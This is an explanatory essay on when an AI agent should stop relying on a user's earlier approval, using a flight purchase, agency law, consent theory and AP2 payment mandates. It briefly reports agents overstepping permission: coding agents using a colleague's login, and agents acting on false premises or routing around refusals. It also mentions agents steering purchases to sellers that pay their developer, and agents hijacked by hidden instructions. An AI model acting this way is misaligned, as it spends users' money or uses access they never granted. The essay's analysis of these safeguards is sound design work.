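# Changed circumstances and when an AI agent should stop relying on earlier consent

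## Why an earlier approval may not cover a later action

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal for someone, choosing its own steps and acting in outside systems as well as answering questions. Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (2026), lists making payments on a user's behalf as one such action in *Agentic AI and consumers*. People often approve an action like this some time before the agent can carry it out. If the facts change in between, someone has to judge whether the approval still holds.

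Take a plain case. On Monday Ana tells her AI assistant to buy a non-refundable flight to a conference for $420, once her employer confirms her leave. The employer takes a while to answer, and by the time it does, any of these things may have happened:

- The fare has risen to $455.
- The fare has risen to $610.
- A seller Ana has never heard of offers the same flight for $95.
- The organisers have moved the conference online.
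- The airline has announced a strike.
- Nothing obvious has changed, but ten days have passed.

Ana probably wouldn't mind the extra $35, but she would be furious to own a non-refundable ticket to a conference that no longer has a venue. The other variants are harder to judge.

Consumers already use agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots to make purchases, as Megan Cerullo reported in CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026). United (2026) announced on 11 November that it would restrict third-party agents, partly because they may make unintended purchases or account changes. It gave no figures for how often that happens. In this example, Ana's airline still accepts bookings from agents.

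### Scope and premises

Ana is the *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Her *approval* is her permission for the agent to do a particular thing or kind of thing, and its *scope* is the set of actions it covers. Some tools make users choose the scope explicitly. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners make permission decisions, gives the examples of Copilot CLI and Codex, coding tools that separate a one-off approval from permission for a session or longer. Ana's approval is a one-off, but its scope is still unclear. "For $420" could mean exactly $420, at most $420, or roughly what the website showed on Monday. The assistant has to interpret those words to tell whether the approval covers $455.

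A *premise* is a fact that the approval took for granted. Ana assumed that the conference would be held in person, that the airline would be flying and that the seller was real. She stated only the condition about her leave, so that is the only thing the assistant has been told to wait for.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, borrow the idea of unspoken premises from linguistics, where the term is presupposition. A user who asks an agent to cancel the reservation for Sophia Silva presupposes that exactly one reservation fits the name. They turn this into a rule for when an agent may act. Write σ for the set of possible states of the world that fit what the agent has observed, and φ for the set of states in which a given claim is true. The claim is settled if σ lies wholly inside φ, refuted if the two sets do not overlap, and open otherwise. The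 agent may act if every claim behind the request meets one of three conditions before the user loses the chance to object:

- the agent's observations settle it;
- the agent has put the claim to the user, who has decided in favour of the act or authorised it as it stands;
- the agent tells the user about it while the act can still be undone.

Ana's ticket is non-refundable, which rules out the last option, so the assistant has to look or ask before it pays. The rule also needs an adjustment for her case, because an observation can go out of date. A visit to the conference website on Monday may have settled that the event was in person, but by Friday the question is open again because the organisers have had four days to change their minds.

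### Promise, consent and authority

"Ana agreed to it" can mean several things, and how much has to change before her agreement stops counting depends on which one is meant. Suppose she has also told the organisers that she will give a talk. That is a promise, and only the organisers can release her from it. It binds her even if she no longer wants to speak, and a higher fare is a poor excuse for not turning up.

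What she gave the assistant is closer to consent, because it permits someone else to do something that would otherwise wrong her, in this case spend her money. Consent can normally be withdrawn at will. Dougherty (2013), in *Fickle consent*, asks why and gives two examples. Alfred arranges for a friend to pierce his ear, then loses his nerve that morning. The friend knows that Alfred always loses his nerve and always regrets it, but still may not pierce the ear. Bethany lets a neighbour cross her lawn, then withdraws permission because she wrongly believes that he took her garden gnome. He still has to walk round, even though he has proof of his innocence. A present refusal therefore defeats past consent even when the reason for it is bad. Dougherty adds that the person must be in a fit state of mind, that other considerations (such as a pursuing mob) can outweigh the refusal, and that binding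 contracts are an exception.

Dougherty explains why consent can be revoked by comparing possible rules and asking which would serve people's interests best. He rejects the more obvious explanation, autonomy, because a person ruled by her own decision of last week is still ruling herself. Healey (2016), in *The Power of Consent*, likewise explains the moral force of consent by the interests of the people involved. If the first consent were final, Alfred would get his earring, and others could plan around him. But people learn more as time passes, and they sometimes permit too much. Dougherty's Antonio, in love, tells his boyfriend to come into his home whenever he likes, and the two later become bitter enemies. Dougherty thinks this favours revocable consent without quite proving the case for it, since people could protect themselves under the stricter rule by attaching conditions. For him,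 the deciding reason is evidence, because past consent has to be pieced together from memory, while a person who is present can be asked, and her answer settles the matter.

That argument only partly carries over to software. The assistant may have an exact log of Monday's conversation, so failing memory is less of a worry. Ana is not in the room, and asking her would interrupt her and perhaps cause a delay during which the fare changes again. Still, the log contains only what she typed, and she remains the best source on what she was taking for granted and whether she still wants to go.

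Authority is different again, because it lets an agent act for another person, the principal, so that the act counts as the principal's own. When the assistant buys the ticket, the contract with the airline is Ana's. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of American agency law, defines *actual authority* by what the agent reasonably believes "at the time of taking action" about the principal's wishes, based on what the principal has said or done. The assistant's authority therefore depends on the situation at the time of the purchase, not on Monday. Under a companion rule, authority ends once changed circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. These rules describe agents who are persons, so they apply to software only by analogy.

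A principal can sometimes be bound by an agent's actions even after the agent has lost actual authority. Under the rule of *apparent authority*, an outsider can hold the principal to a deal if the principal's words or actions led the outsider to reasonably believe that the agent was authorised. If Ana connected the assistant to her airline account, the airline may be able to hold her to a ticket purchase that the assistant had no actual authority to make.

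### How much has to change

Contracts are hard to escape because the other party relies on them. Courts release a party only when circumstances change drastically, for example when an event destroys the purpose on which both sides based the bargain (*frustration of purpose*). Dougherty makes a similar argument about the ethics of consent, that contractual consent should be hard to revoke when the other party relies heavily on it and the person who gave it has little to lose, as when a landlord lets a flat.

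Before the purchase, nobody relies on Ana's approval in this way. The airline has sold nothing, and the assistant loses nothing if she says no. Because the interests at stake are almost entirely hers, a much smaller change can justify asking her again. The useful threshold is a *material change*, one that could reasonably alter her decision to approve. An extra $190 on the fare is a good reason to message her, even though it would not release her from a promise to the organisers.

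Once the assistant has paid, the airline has a sale to rely on, the ticket is non-refundable, and Ana needs something close to a catastrophe to get her money back. Just before payment is the last point at which the assistant can ask Ana and she can still say no without losing the fare.

The agent still need not ask about everything, since Ana delegated the job so as not to think about it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-day workshop in Valencia where thirty experts discussed such problems. The paper criticises the habit of treating consent as a single event, and notes that the same authorisation may carry different weight from one day to the next. It also expects that asking for consent at every decision would fail as cookie banners have, with people clicking through out of habit. It leaves open where to set the threshold for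 asking. These are expert judgements rather than measurements, but they seem plausible given how people treat cookie banners.

### Four ways for an approval to fail

Sometimes the principal has withdrawn the earlier approval. On Wednesday Ana writes "don't book the flight", and she can do so for any reason. Under the American Law Institute's rules, a revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it, but the assistant may not read Ana's message before paying. Jenkins and colleagues point out that if one agent has passed work to another, the second may carry on as though the consent still stood. Even a plain refusal can fail to stop an agent. One practitioner quoted in *Let the Agent Do It?* turned down several permission requests, watched the agent try another approach, and could not tell whether it still respected the boundary.

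In other cases the approval never covered the act. Say the assistant buys the flight and then adds a hotel because rooms near the venue are filling up. Nothing has changed since Monday, but Ana never approved a hotel. The assistant has *overreached*, meaning it has done more than she would allow without asking. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) tested coding agents for this by continuing real work sessions with simulated users. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to upload code and propose it for merging. The agent's own login fails, and a colleague's valid login sits in a nearby file. The user has given permission to upload the code, but not to do it under someone else's name. Depending on the model, the agent misused the colleague's login in between 1 and 6 of every 100 sessions.

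An approval can also rest on a premise that was false from the start. Perhaps the organisers had moved the conference online on Sunday, and Ana had missed the email. Zhao and colleagues built tasks like this. In one, a user asks an agent to deactivate an employee's account and says she is not assigned to any project, but the record shows one assignment. The 27 earlier models that acted reliably when the claim was true still went ahead in 28% of runs when it was false, and in 67% when the user left the claim out and the record stayed the same. The newest Claude and GPT models tested never acted on a false claim. Not all of the 67% is error, since a user who never mentions projects may not care about them. But the gap suggests that stating a premise gives an agent something to check against the record, which is a reason to put Ana's premises into words on Monday.

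Lastly, circumstances may change after the approval. The conference was in person when Ana approved the ticket on Monday, but it moved online on Wednesday. She was right at the time, she has withdrawn nothing, and her words still describe the purchase exactly. She may not even know about the move. Dougherty's principle does not settle this case, because there is no present refusal that conflicts with her past consent. One could read an unstated condition into every approval, such as "provided nothing important changes", and for Ana's flight that is probably close to what she meant. But someone still has to work out which changes matter to her and notice them in time. The agent can catch a change made after Monday's approval only by checking again just before it pays.

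### The steps

One simple policy would be to confirm every serious action. In the Competition and Markets Authority's illustration of a shopping agent, the agent carries out approved actions but alerts the user before high-impact or irreversible ones. A non-refundable ticket is irreversible, so Ana would hear from her assistant even if nothing had changed since Monday. A procedure that looks for changes can spare her some of those messages. It has to start from a precise record, and *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), on the design of approval prompts, recommends showing the reviewer the exact action that will run and checking again if its details change after the review. For Ana's assistant the work goes in this order:

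1. State the test: given what the assistant can find out now, would Ana still want this purchase made?
2. Record what she approved, including the limits, the premises and the date.
3. Just before paying, check the premises again and look for newer messages from her.
4. Weigh whatever has changed: whether this is still the same action, whether it still serves its purpose, the price, any new risks and the time that has passed.
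5. Proceed, ask Ana to decide again in the light of the change (*re-consent*), or stop.

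## The rule from agency law: when authority ends without being revoked

Ana's assistant first had to judge whether she would still want the purchase, given what it could now find out. That test comes from the rule on changed circumstances in section 3.09(2) of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, which applies when "the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal no longer would assent". Rasmusen (1995) points out in *The Economics of Agency Law and Contract Formation* that a restatement does not bind judges, who follow the decisions of their own state.

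### How the test works

An agent can draw conclusions only from facts of which it has notice. If the organisers decide at noon to move the conference online and announce it at one, an assistant that pays at half past twelve still acts with authority. Notice includes facts that the agent had reason to know, as well as those it knew. Once Ana has connected her inbox to the assistant, an unread email from the organisers probably counts, but it is less clear whether an announcement on their website does. The test in the previous restatement, of 1958, was "the facts as he knows or should know them", in the passage that Rasmusen quotes. What software should know presumably depends on how easily it can look things up.

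The next part of the test is what the agent should conclude from those facts. Under section 2.02, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), an agent may do what the principal named or implied, plus whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. A courier who has to drive a package across the country may buy petrol at the principal's expense. The casebook also describes Paul, who hires Adam to buy some first-edition gaming books. Adam may sign an ordinary purchase contract, but he has no authority to sign one in which the seller, Paul's enemy from junior high school, has added a clause that would send any claim over the old bullying to arbitration. A court held that a tax and estate-planning lawyer lacked authority to sign an arbitration agreement in a hospital admission form. If the airline's checkout page has begun to bundle Ana's fare with a paid membership since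 Monday, her approval of the flight doesn't cover the membership.

An agent should put what it knows of the principal's own wishes before any general idea of what people want. Under section 2.02, it has to follow any meaning it knows the principal gives to her words, and what a reasonable person would understand matters only where it knows of no such meaning. If Ana has mentioned that she is really making a trip to see her sister, who lives in the city hosting a conference, the assistant should not conclude that she has lost interest in the ticket when the conference moves online, even though most people would drop the trip.

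These provisions leave a gap when it is unclear whether the principal would still agree. Let *p* be the probability that she would, given everything the agent has notice of. Under section 2.01, the agent has actual authority only if it reasonably believes that she wants the act done, so *p* has to be fairly high. Under section 3.09(2), authority ends only if the agent should conclude that she would refuse, so *p* has to be low. The Restatement doesn't set a number for either threshold. For the $455 fare, *p* might be 0.95, and for the online conference 0.05. For the $610 fare, it could easily be 0.5, which gives the assistant no good grounds to believe that Ana would agree or to conclude that she would refuse.

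Section 2.01 seems to rule out the purchase, since an agent without the belief has no actual authority, whether or not earlier authority has formally ended. One could reply that Ana's words on Monday keep the belief reasonable until something defeats it. That argument has some merit for a human agent who cannot reach the principal. It is much weaker when the assistant can message Ana, which is why it should take less doubt to justify asking her than to conclude that her approval has plainly lapsed.

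### Silver, oil and war

The 1958 restatement went into more detail about what might end an agent's authority. Sections 105 to 109 covered the passing of time (a reasonable period, if the principal had set none), the completion of the job, events the principal had specified, unspecified events, and changes in value or business conditions. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006) has replaced that version, and section 3.09(2) now covers unspecified events and market changes in a single general rule. The older list is still a useful reminder of what to look for.

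The textbook chapter *Liability of Principal and Agent; Termination of Agency* gives the standard example of a change in value. A principal wants an agent to buy silver, and the price unexpectedly doubles overnight. According to the chapter, one might reasonably infer that the agency has ended or is suspended.

Notice is no problem here, because an agent can hardly buy silver without seeing the price. The inference is also easy to defend if the agent knows nothing about its principal, since most people who order a commodity have some rough cost in mind, and at twice that cost many of them would buy less, wait or give up. But the answer can change with a little more information about the principal:

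- A jeweller who wanted to top up her stock can wait for the price to settle.
- An investor who expected silver to rise has just missed the rise, and may or may not think that there is more to come.
- A trader who has promised to deliver silver on Friday still needs it, and may be desperate to buy before the price goes up again.

An agent that knows it is working for the trader should treat its authority as continuing. If it is working for the jeweller, it should hold off, and if it is working for the investor, it should ask. A change in circumstances may also suspend authority rather than end it. If silver falls back to its old price on Thursday, the jeweller's agent no longer has a reason to hold off and can presumably buy without a fresh approval. An instruction to buy "whatever the price" would have avoided the question.

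The example is easy because the price doubles. It is little help with increases of 8% or 45%, which are what Ana faces.

In *Brown v. Musgrave* (Court of Appeals of Texas, 1920), a landowner had listed about thirteen acres near Burkburnett with a broker, Nichols, for $3,000. In July 1918 an oil well on the neighbouring farm proved to be a large producer, and one witness testified that leases in the area quadrupled in value before noon on the 24th. The next day Nichols signed a contract to sell the land for $3,000 without telling the owner, who was away in Oklahoma, about the well. The jury found that a person of ordinary prudence in Nichols's position would have told the owner before making the contract.

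The buyer sued for the land and lost. Nichols had obtained the exact listing price, but the judges held that this was not enough because he had a duty to disclose what he knew. The case is not a pure application of the silver rule. The jury also found that Nichols and the buyer had colluded, and that the owner had listed the land subject to his own approval. The court relied on the broker's breach of trust and did not hold that his authority had lapsed when the oil came in. Still, the case shows that an agent gets little protection from following the letter of an old instruction when it knows that the facts behind the price have changed.

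In another case, the outbreak of the Civil War did not end an agent's authority. In 1859 a US army lieutenant named Ransom and his wife signed a power of attorney, a document that authorised another man to sell some vacant land in Washington for them. The taxes on it were a burden and they wanted the money. Then the war broke out, Ransom joined the Confederate army, and his wife followed him south. Their agent sold the land in late 1864 or early 1865. After Ransom's wife died, her heirs tried to undo the sale, arguing that the war had revoked the power.

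The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this in *Williams v. Paine* (1898). War does end some agencies, such as that of an insurance agent who has to keep sending premiums across enemy lines. For other agencies, the justices looked at the principal's interest. If continuing the agency would impose a new burden on her or plainly be against her interest, someone has to prove that she assented. If continuing is clearly in her interest, courts presume that she did. The war had not changed Mrs Ransom's reasons for selling, and the taxes were still due.

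The two cases suggest that whether an approval has lapsed depends on whether an event affected the principal's reasons for wanting the deal, and that the size of the event is a poor guide. A civil war did not end the power of attorney, but a well on the farm next door made a quiet sale at the listed price improper. For Ana, a change of government in the destination country might matter less than a two-line email from the organisers.

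### Present wishes and the agent's own judgement

Deborah DeMott, the Reporter (lead drafter) for the Third Restatement, gives the strongest defence of reading old instructions in the light of new facts. In *Defining agency and its scope*, DeMott (2015) argues that an agent is an extension of the principal, whereas some other fiduciaries (people who owe loyalty to someone else) act as substitutes and have to work out what would be in a beneficiary's best interests. An agent's principal is still around, keeps the power to give new instructions, and bears the legal consequences of what the agent does. The agent should therefore interpret the principal's instructions faithfully, as it reasonably understands the principal would wish at the time it decides how to act.

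This could give an agent an excuse to do what it thinks best. Suppose the assistant reads that the conference's main speaker has dropped out, decides that the trip is now poor value, and doesn't buy the ticket. On DeMott's account, this is a mistake because the assistant has substituted its own view of Ana's interests for her wishes. Unless she has indicated that she was going to hear that speaker, the assistant has no basis for concluding that she no longer wants the ticket. It can tell her the news, but it can't treat her approval as void.

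The opposite case is more dangerous. The assistant finds that only the $610 fare is left, reasons that Ana cares about this conference, and buys the ticket. That purchase could be defended if "for $420" was only her impression of the going rate, but not if she said "at most $420", because the American Law Institute's section 8.09 requires an agent to stay within its actual authority and to obey lawful instructions. An agent may not reinterpret a clear limit because of what it thinks the principal would say now.

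Under section 3.09(2), changed circumstances can also take away an agent's authority but never add to it. If an agent wrongly concludes that Ana would refuse, she can correct it with one message, but if it wrongly concludes that she would agree, it has spent her money on a non-refundable ticket. Stopping has drawbacks too, such as a fare that may rise in the meantime, but for most purchases this difference is a good reason to let agents infer refusal more freely than consent.

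A principal's present wishes limit an agent only so far as the agent has evidence of them. If Ana loses interest in the conference on Wednesday and tells nobody, the assistant still has authority on Friday. This is compatible with DeMott's point that a principal's consent, once given, persists in the background and can bind her to a deal she would by then prefer to avoid.

DeMott's argument is convincing about what an agent should try to find out, but it is weaker as a safeguard, because even a sincere guess about the principal's wishes is still the agent's own. Judges were once relaxed about such guesses. In *Kip v. Howes* (New York, 1869), the court presumed that a principal would not continue an authority that later events had made useless. It based this presumption on the knowledge of human character and motives that everyone is supposed to gain from experience. Whether an AI agent has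 that knowledge needs to be tested, and the law of 1869 gives no reason to assume it. When there is little evidence of the principal's wishes, the more useful part of DeMott's argument is that the principal is still there to ask.

### Who bears the loss if the agent acts anyway

Suppose the organisers' email reaches Ana's connected inbox on Wednesday, but the assistant still buys the $420 ticket on Friday. Its actual authority has ended, but under the American Law Institute's section 3.11, its apparent authority lasts until an outsider can no longer reasonably believe the assistant is authorised. The airline saw a normal booking from a familiar account, so Ana probably has to pay.

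The textbook chapter with the silver example calls this *lingering authority*. In its exercise on the topic, an agent's contract to buy lumber for a principal ends on 31 July, and on 1 August he buys $150,000 worth from a seller he has dealt with before. A seller who hadn't heard that the contract had ended would have a strong claim against the principal, so the chapter advises notifying everyone who might still deal with the agent. For Ana, this means disconnecting the assistant from her airline account as well as telling it to stop.

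The court in *Kip v. Howes* was even more generous to outsiders. Even someone who knew of the change could assume that the agency continued until a reasonable time to tell the principal had passed. News travelled slowly in 1869. Now that a message takes seconds, the same reasoning would let an outsider rely on the agency only very briefly after learning of the change.

Private limits may not protect the principal either. Rasmusen describes *Watteau v. Fenwick*, an 1892 English case about a beer-house whose manager had his own name over the door. The brewers who owned the business had forbidden him to buy anything except bottled ales and mineral waters. He bought cigars and Bovril on credit, and the brewers had to pay the supplier, who had never heard of them. A shop would likewise not know about a spending cap that Ana had mentioned only to her assistant.

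Rasmusen has an economic explanation for rules like these. Let *R* be the loss when an agent makes a contract that the principal doesn't want, and let *c*ₚ and *c*ₜ be what the principal and the third party spend on avoiding such mistakes. The probability of a mistake, *f*(*c*ₚ, *c*ₜ), falls as either of them takes more care. Leaving aside what the agent costs, the total bill is

*f*(*c*ₚ, *c*ₜ) × *R* + *c*ₚ + *c*ₜ

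and it is lowest when each side takes care up to the point where another dollar of care saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. If courts always enforce mistaken contracts, the third party has no reason to take any care. If they never do, the principal has none. Rasmusen concludes that the loss should generally fall on whoever could have avoided the mistake more cheaply.

Suppose that in Ana's case, checking the conference website one last time costs five cents and cuts the chance of buying a useless $420 ticket from 3% to 1%, which saves $8.40 on average. The airline could get the same information only by asking its passengers why they are flying, so Ana's side should bear the loss. An order for forty seats in one passenger's name would be different, because the airline's system could catch it at almost no cost.

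Rasmusen's model assumes that the agent bears none of the risk, perhaps because it lacks the money. That assumption fits software, but the model leaves out the company that usually builds or supplies an AI agent. That company could add the five-cent check once for all its users, so by Rasmusen's logic, it will often be better for the company to bear the loss than for Ana to bear it.

A human agent may have to bear some of the loss. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent who may spend up to $100 on sending a document but spends $150 without authority, and so has to cover the other $50. According to the textbook chapter, an agent who makes a contract with no authority at all is also liable to the outsider, because the agent has implicitly guaranteed that the authority exists. Ana's assistant has no bank account, so these rules don't help her unless the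 company behind it agrees to pay or a court orders the company to.

Ana can also keep the deal by *ratifying* it. A principal who was not bound by an act becomes bound if she accepts it after learning of it. Mrs Ransom ratified the sale by taking her share of the purchase money in 1865, knowing all the facts, and approving of the sale until she died in 1881. The U.S. Supreme Court treated this as conclusive. If the assistant pays $610 without authority and Ana replies "fine, thanks", she is bound by the purchase. But her reply shows only that she accepted this purchase, not that she gave the assistant standing permission to overspend.

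In 2024 the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that countries can enact. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. It makes a narrow exception for unexpected actions. The other party may not rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

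Both conditions have to hold. The forty seats might meet them, but the single ticket to a conference that has moved online almost certainly would not, because the airline cannot know that anything is wrong. Even the first condition is doubtful, since the assistant bought exactly what Ana had asked for. The article is aimed at systems that behave strangely, and an agent acting on an outdated approval may look normal from outside.

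### Whether the rule can apply to software

Kleinberger (2011) states in a textbook on agency law that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. The Restatement's definition supports this view. It defines agency as a relationship between two persons, in which the agent agrees to act for the principal and under the principal's control, and owes the principal loyalty. Ana's assistant hasn't agreed to anything in the legal sense, it can't owe her a duty, and a court can't fine it.

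Riedl and Desai, a computer scientist and a law professor, argue that agency law is useful for designing software agents, though they accept that these differ from human agents. Lawyers and AI developers, they say, both have to work with instructions that can't cover every situation. Lawyers deal with this through implied authority, the duty of loyalty and the threat of liability. Developers rely on *value alignment*, training a system to act in line with human values, usually summed up as being helpful, honest and harmless.

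Riedl and Desai use groceries to show where this falls short. A shopping agent once bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. They imagine a user who sends out an agent just after an outbreak of bird flu. The user would normally want the best price, but now the agent has to weigh a much higher price against going without a staple food. In computer science terms, the best policy is non-stationary: the right response to the same instruction changes as the world does. The silver example makes the same point in legal terms. General training in harmlessness won't settle whether the agent should buy the eggs, because a high price isn't harmful in the sense developers usually mean.

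Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, also uses agency law, together with the economics of delegation, but mainly to identify problems. For example, if a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months, it is unclear which methods the user has implicitly ruled out and when the agent should come back for consent. Agency law is useful for identifying such questions, but Kolt is much less confident about the usual remedies, because incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on systems that act at great speed and make decisions nobody can interpret. A broker in Nichols's position has reason to worry about a lawsuit before he signs, but an AI agent doesn't unless its developer has built in some equivalent.

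Kleinberger's objection is sound as a statement of law, and it matters when Section 3.09(2) is used to help decide who is legally responsible for an unwanted purchase, because software is not a legal person. But the section also describes when a careful agent should stop, and a developer can build that into a product without waiting for a court to recognise the product as an agent. The developer would have to decide which facts the system checks, which of the user's known wishes it considers, and what it does when *p* is neither high nor low.

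Those decisions again raise the question of loyalty, which Riedl and Desai think developers have neglected. They describe an agent that finds an item for $425 from one seller and $450 from another, and buys it for $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The user may never learn about the cheaper offer. A company that earns a commission on each completed booking has a similar reason to set the test loosely, so that its assistant concludes a little too often that Ana would still say yes.

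## Recording what was approved and what it assumed

If Ana and her assistant write down what her approval covers, a company that earns a commission on each booking will find it harder to stretch that approval. "Yes, book it" doesn't help, because nobody can check a purchase against those words a week later. Goodwin, an American law firm, tells payment companies in its June 2026 alert *Authorizing Agentic Payments* that a voice prompt or a ticked box is not enough. The record should show what the customer reviewed and authorised, when, and under what conditions.

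Suppose that on Monday the assistant asks what "for $420" means, and Ana answers that she would go up to $480. The assistant can then show her a record like this one and ask her to correct it:

| Field | Entry for Ana's flight |
|---|---|
| Act | Buy one seat on the flight that Ana picked on Monday; a non-refundable ticket is fine |
| Limits | At most $480 in total, paid to the airline itself; one purchase, no extras |
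| Condition | Ana's employer has confirmed her leave |
| Purpose | To attend the conference in person |
| Premises | The organisers still plan to hold it in person on the same dates; the airline still plans to fly that day |
| Expiry | Midnight next Monday |
| If something fails | Leave refused: drop the task. Anything else: hold off and ask Ana. No reply: don't buy |

The record includes the purpose so that the agent can catch changes nobody listed. If the destination country stops admitting holders of Ana's passport, every premise in the table still holds, but the ticket is now useless to her.

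A premise is worth writing down if it could fail before the purchase and its failure would change Ana's answer. The city will still have an airport next Monday, and Ana doesn't care if the type of aircraft changes, so neither needs recording. Writing down the premises that matter also gives the assistant something to check, as the results of Zhao and colleagues suggested.

The assistant will usually draft the record, so it should mark which entries came from Ana and which it guessed. It might guess that she is travelling "to attend the conference in person" when she is going to see her sister, and she can correct that only if she sees it.

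### What fixes the scope of consent

No record covers everything. Goodwin describes an agent that books a connecting flight that meets all the user's specifications but leaves only one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an implicit condition. Whether that argument works depends on what determines the scope of consent, which philosophers disagree about.

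*The Scope of Consent* (Dougherty, 2021) compares three answers to what determines the scope of consent. One is that the scope depends on the private intentions of the person who consents. The chapter *The Permissive Intention Principle* defends this on grounds of autonomy, arguing that controlling whether you consent is worth little unless you also control what you consent to. Another answer is that consent covers what the two people have successfully communicated to each other. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* similarly holds that valid consent requires both sides to share an understanding of how the boundaries between them will change.

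Dougherty himself thinks that consent is behaviour that expresses a person's will about how someone else may act, and that its scope depends on certain evidence about how to interpret that behaviour. His reason is that people appeal to consent to justify what they have done, and it is hard to justify an act by something you had no way of knowing.

These views lead to different conclusions about Ana's flight if the assistant never asked about the price. Suppose she privately meant $420 as a hard ceiling, but on her last four trips she named a price in the same way and thanked the assistant for paying a little more. The fare is now $455. If consent depends on private intention, she did not consent to the purchase. The same is true if consent depends on communication, because she and the assistant never reached an understanding about higher fares. On Dougherty's view, her consent probably covers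 the purchase, since the four earlier trips are good evidence that she was naming a rough price.

Ana might instead be willing to pay $455 but have forgotten that, a year ago, she saved an instruction never to exceed the price she names. The purchase would then fall within what she intended to approve, even though the saved instruction is evidence against it.

The online conference raises a different problem for the intention view, which holds that a person's intention divides possible acts into those she permits and those she doesn't. Ana never thought about buying a ticket to an event that had moved online, so it is unclear whether her intention permits the purchase. The evidence view takes more into account, including the purpose in her record.

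Alexander, Hurd and Westen, in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, reply to Dougherty's earlier argument that consent, like a promise, has to be communicated. They agree that promises do, but hold that consent is just an attitude and can change what others may do even if nobody hears of it. If they are right, an assistant that pays $455 when Ana secretly doesn't mind has not wronged her. That seems correct about whether she has grounds for complaint. But it doesn't help the assistant decide at the checkout, because the assistant doesn't know that Ana doesn't mind and would be right only by luck.

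Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, objects that Dougherty treats duties to check as questions about consent itself. If Ichikawa is right, an assistant that never looks at Ana's saved instruction may have had her consent but still been careless. The distinction could matter in a dispute, but the assistant should have looked either way.

The evidence view fits best for deciding what an agent should do. The assistant has only evidence to go on, and what an agent reasonably believes also matters in agency law. The drawback is that Ana may turn out to have permitted something she never meant to. Dougherty accepts that no account can both give the consenting person full control over the scope of consent and guarantee that the other person can find out what that scope is. This conflict is much smaller when Ana has read and corrected a record, because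 her intention, the shared understanding and the evidence will then mostly agree.

### How payment mandates store an approval

A *mandate* is a written or digitally signed record of what an agent may do and within what limits. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, defines mandates for purchases by AI agents. Google explains in *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that it is handing AP2 to this industry association for open standards to keep the protocol independent of any one platform. A FIDO working group with chairs from Mastercard and Visa is using AP2 as a starting point. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, points out that a user may consent in advance and the agent may act later, but fraud systems and regulators still need to be able to determine what the user authorised.

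The current version, set out in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses two mandates for each purchase. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate shows the companies handling the payment, such as the card network, what the agent may pay. Each can be closed or open.

A closed mandate covers one exact checkout. If Ana is at her screen when the assistant reaches the payment page, she sees the flight, the seller and the total, and signs for those. The mandate includes a code computed from the checkout's contents, so if anyone changes the fare afterwards, the code no longer matches. This kind of approval has almost no time to go out of date, but Ana has to be there to give it.

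An open mandate is for purchases that the agent makes while the user is away. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of someone who wants a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100. It works like this:

1. The agent repeats back what it thinks it should buy, and drafts a set of constraints.
2. The user reads them on a screen that no AI model controls, and approves them with a fingerprint or something similar.
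3. The signed mandate includes the agent's public key, so that nobody else can use it.
4. When the agent finds a suitable checkout, it signs a closed mandate with its own key and sends both mandates.
5. Ordinary code run by the merchant and the payment companies tests the purchase against each constraint.

AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably stop attackers from hijacking an agent with hidden instructions. The limits have to hold even when the agent has been hijacked, so the final test doesn't rely on a language model's judgement.

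The constraints can limit the merchants and items, the payee, the card or account, the amount and the payment date. For repeated payments, they can also limit how often the agent pays, how many times, and how much in total. A user could allow one payment a month, up to twelve times, within a budget of $1,000. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish the job, and the sample mandates in its documentation last one hour.

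### What a mandate leaves out

Most of the limits in Ana's record are easy to write into the mandate. It would name the airline as the only merchant and payee, the flight as the only item, $480 as the maximum and next Monday as the last date for payment. The $455 fare would then pass and the $610 fare would fail. The $95 offer would fail because its seller isn't the named merchant, and after ten days the mandate would have expired. But the purchase would still pass if the organisers had moved the conference online or the airline had announced a strike.

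This is because the code compares the constraints only with the closed mandate, which contains things like the items, payee, amount and date. It contains nothing about the conference or Ana's leave, so the assistant has to enforce the leave condition itself.

Developers can add new constraints to AP2 by giving each one a name, a format and a rule for evaluating it. They could add one for "the event is still in person", but the airline would then have to look up the conference, and would learn why Ana is travelling. Airlines that didn't yet support the constraint would block every purchase that used it, because the code must treat any constraint it doesn't recognise as failed. Such an airline could return an error that brings Ana back to approve the exact checkout. This is safe, but she would have to come back even if the conference hadn't changed.

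It seems more practical to keep the premises in the assistant's own record and check them just before it signs the closed mandate. AP2's documentation already suggests having ordinary code verify the mandate at that point. But the company behind the assistant controls the check, and the airline can't tell whether the check took place.

*ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in business payments. A company approves several payouts in advance, along with some alternative recipients, and later chooses a final plan. Until the payment service can verify that choice, a hijacked agent can still pay a recipient from a discarded plan, with the right amount and a valid signature. The usual checks confirm that the company once approved the transfer, but not that it belongs to the current plan.

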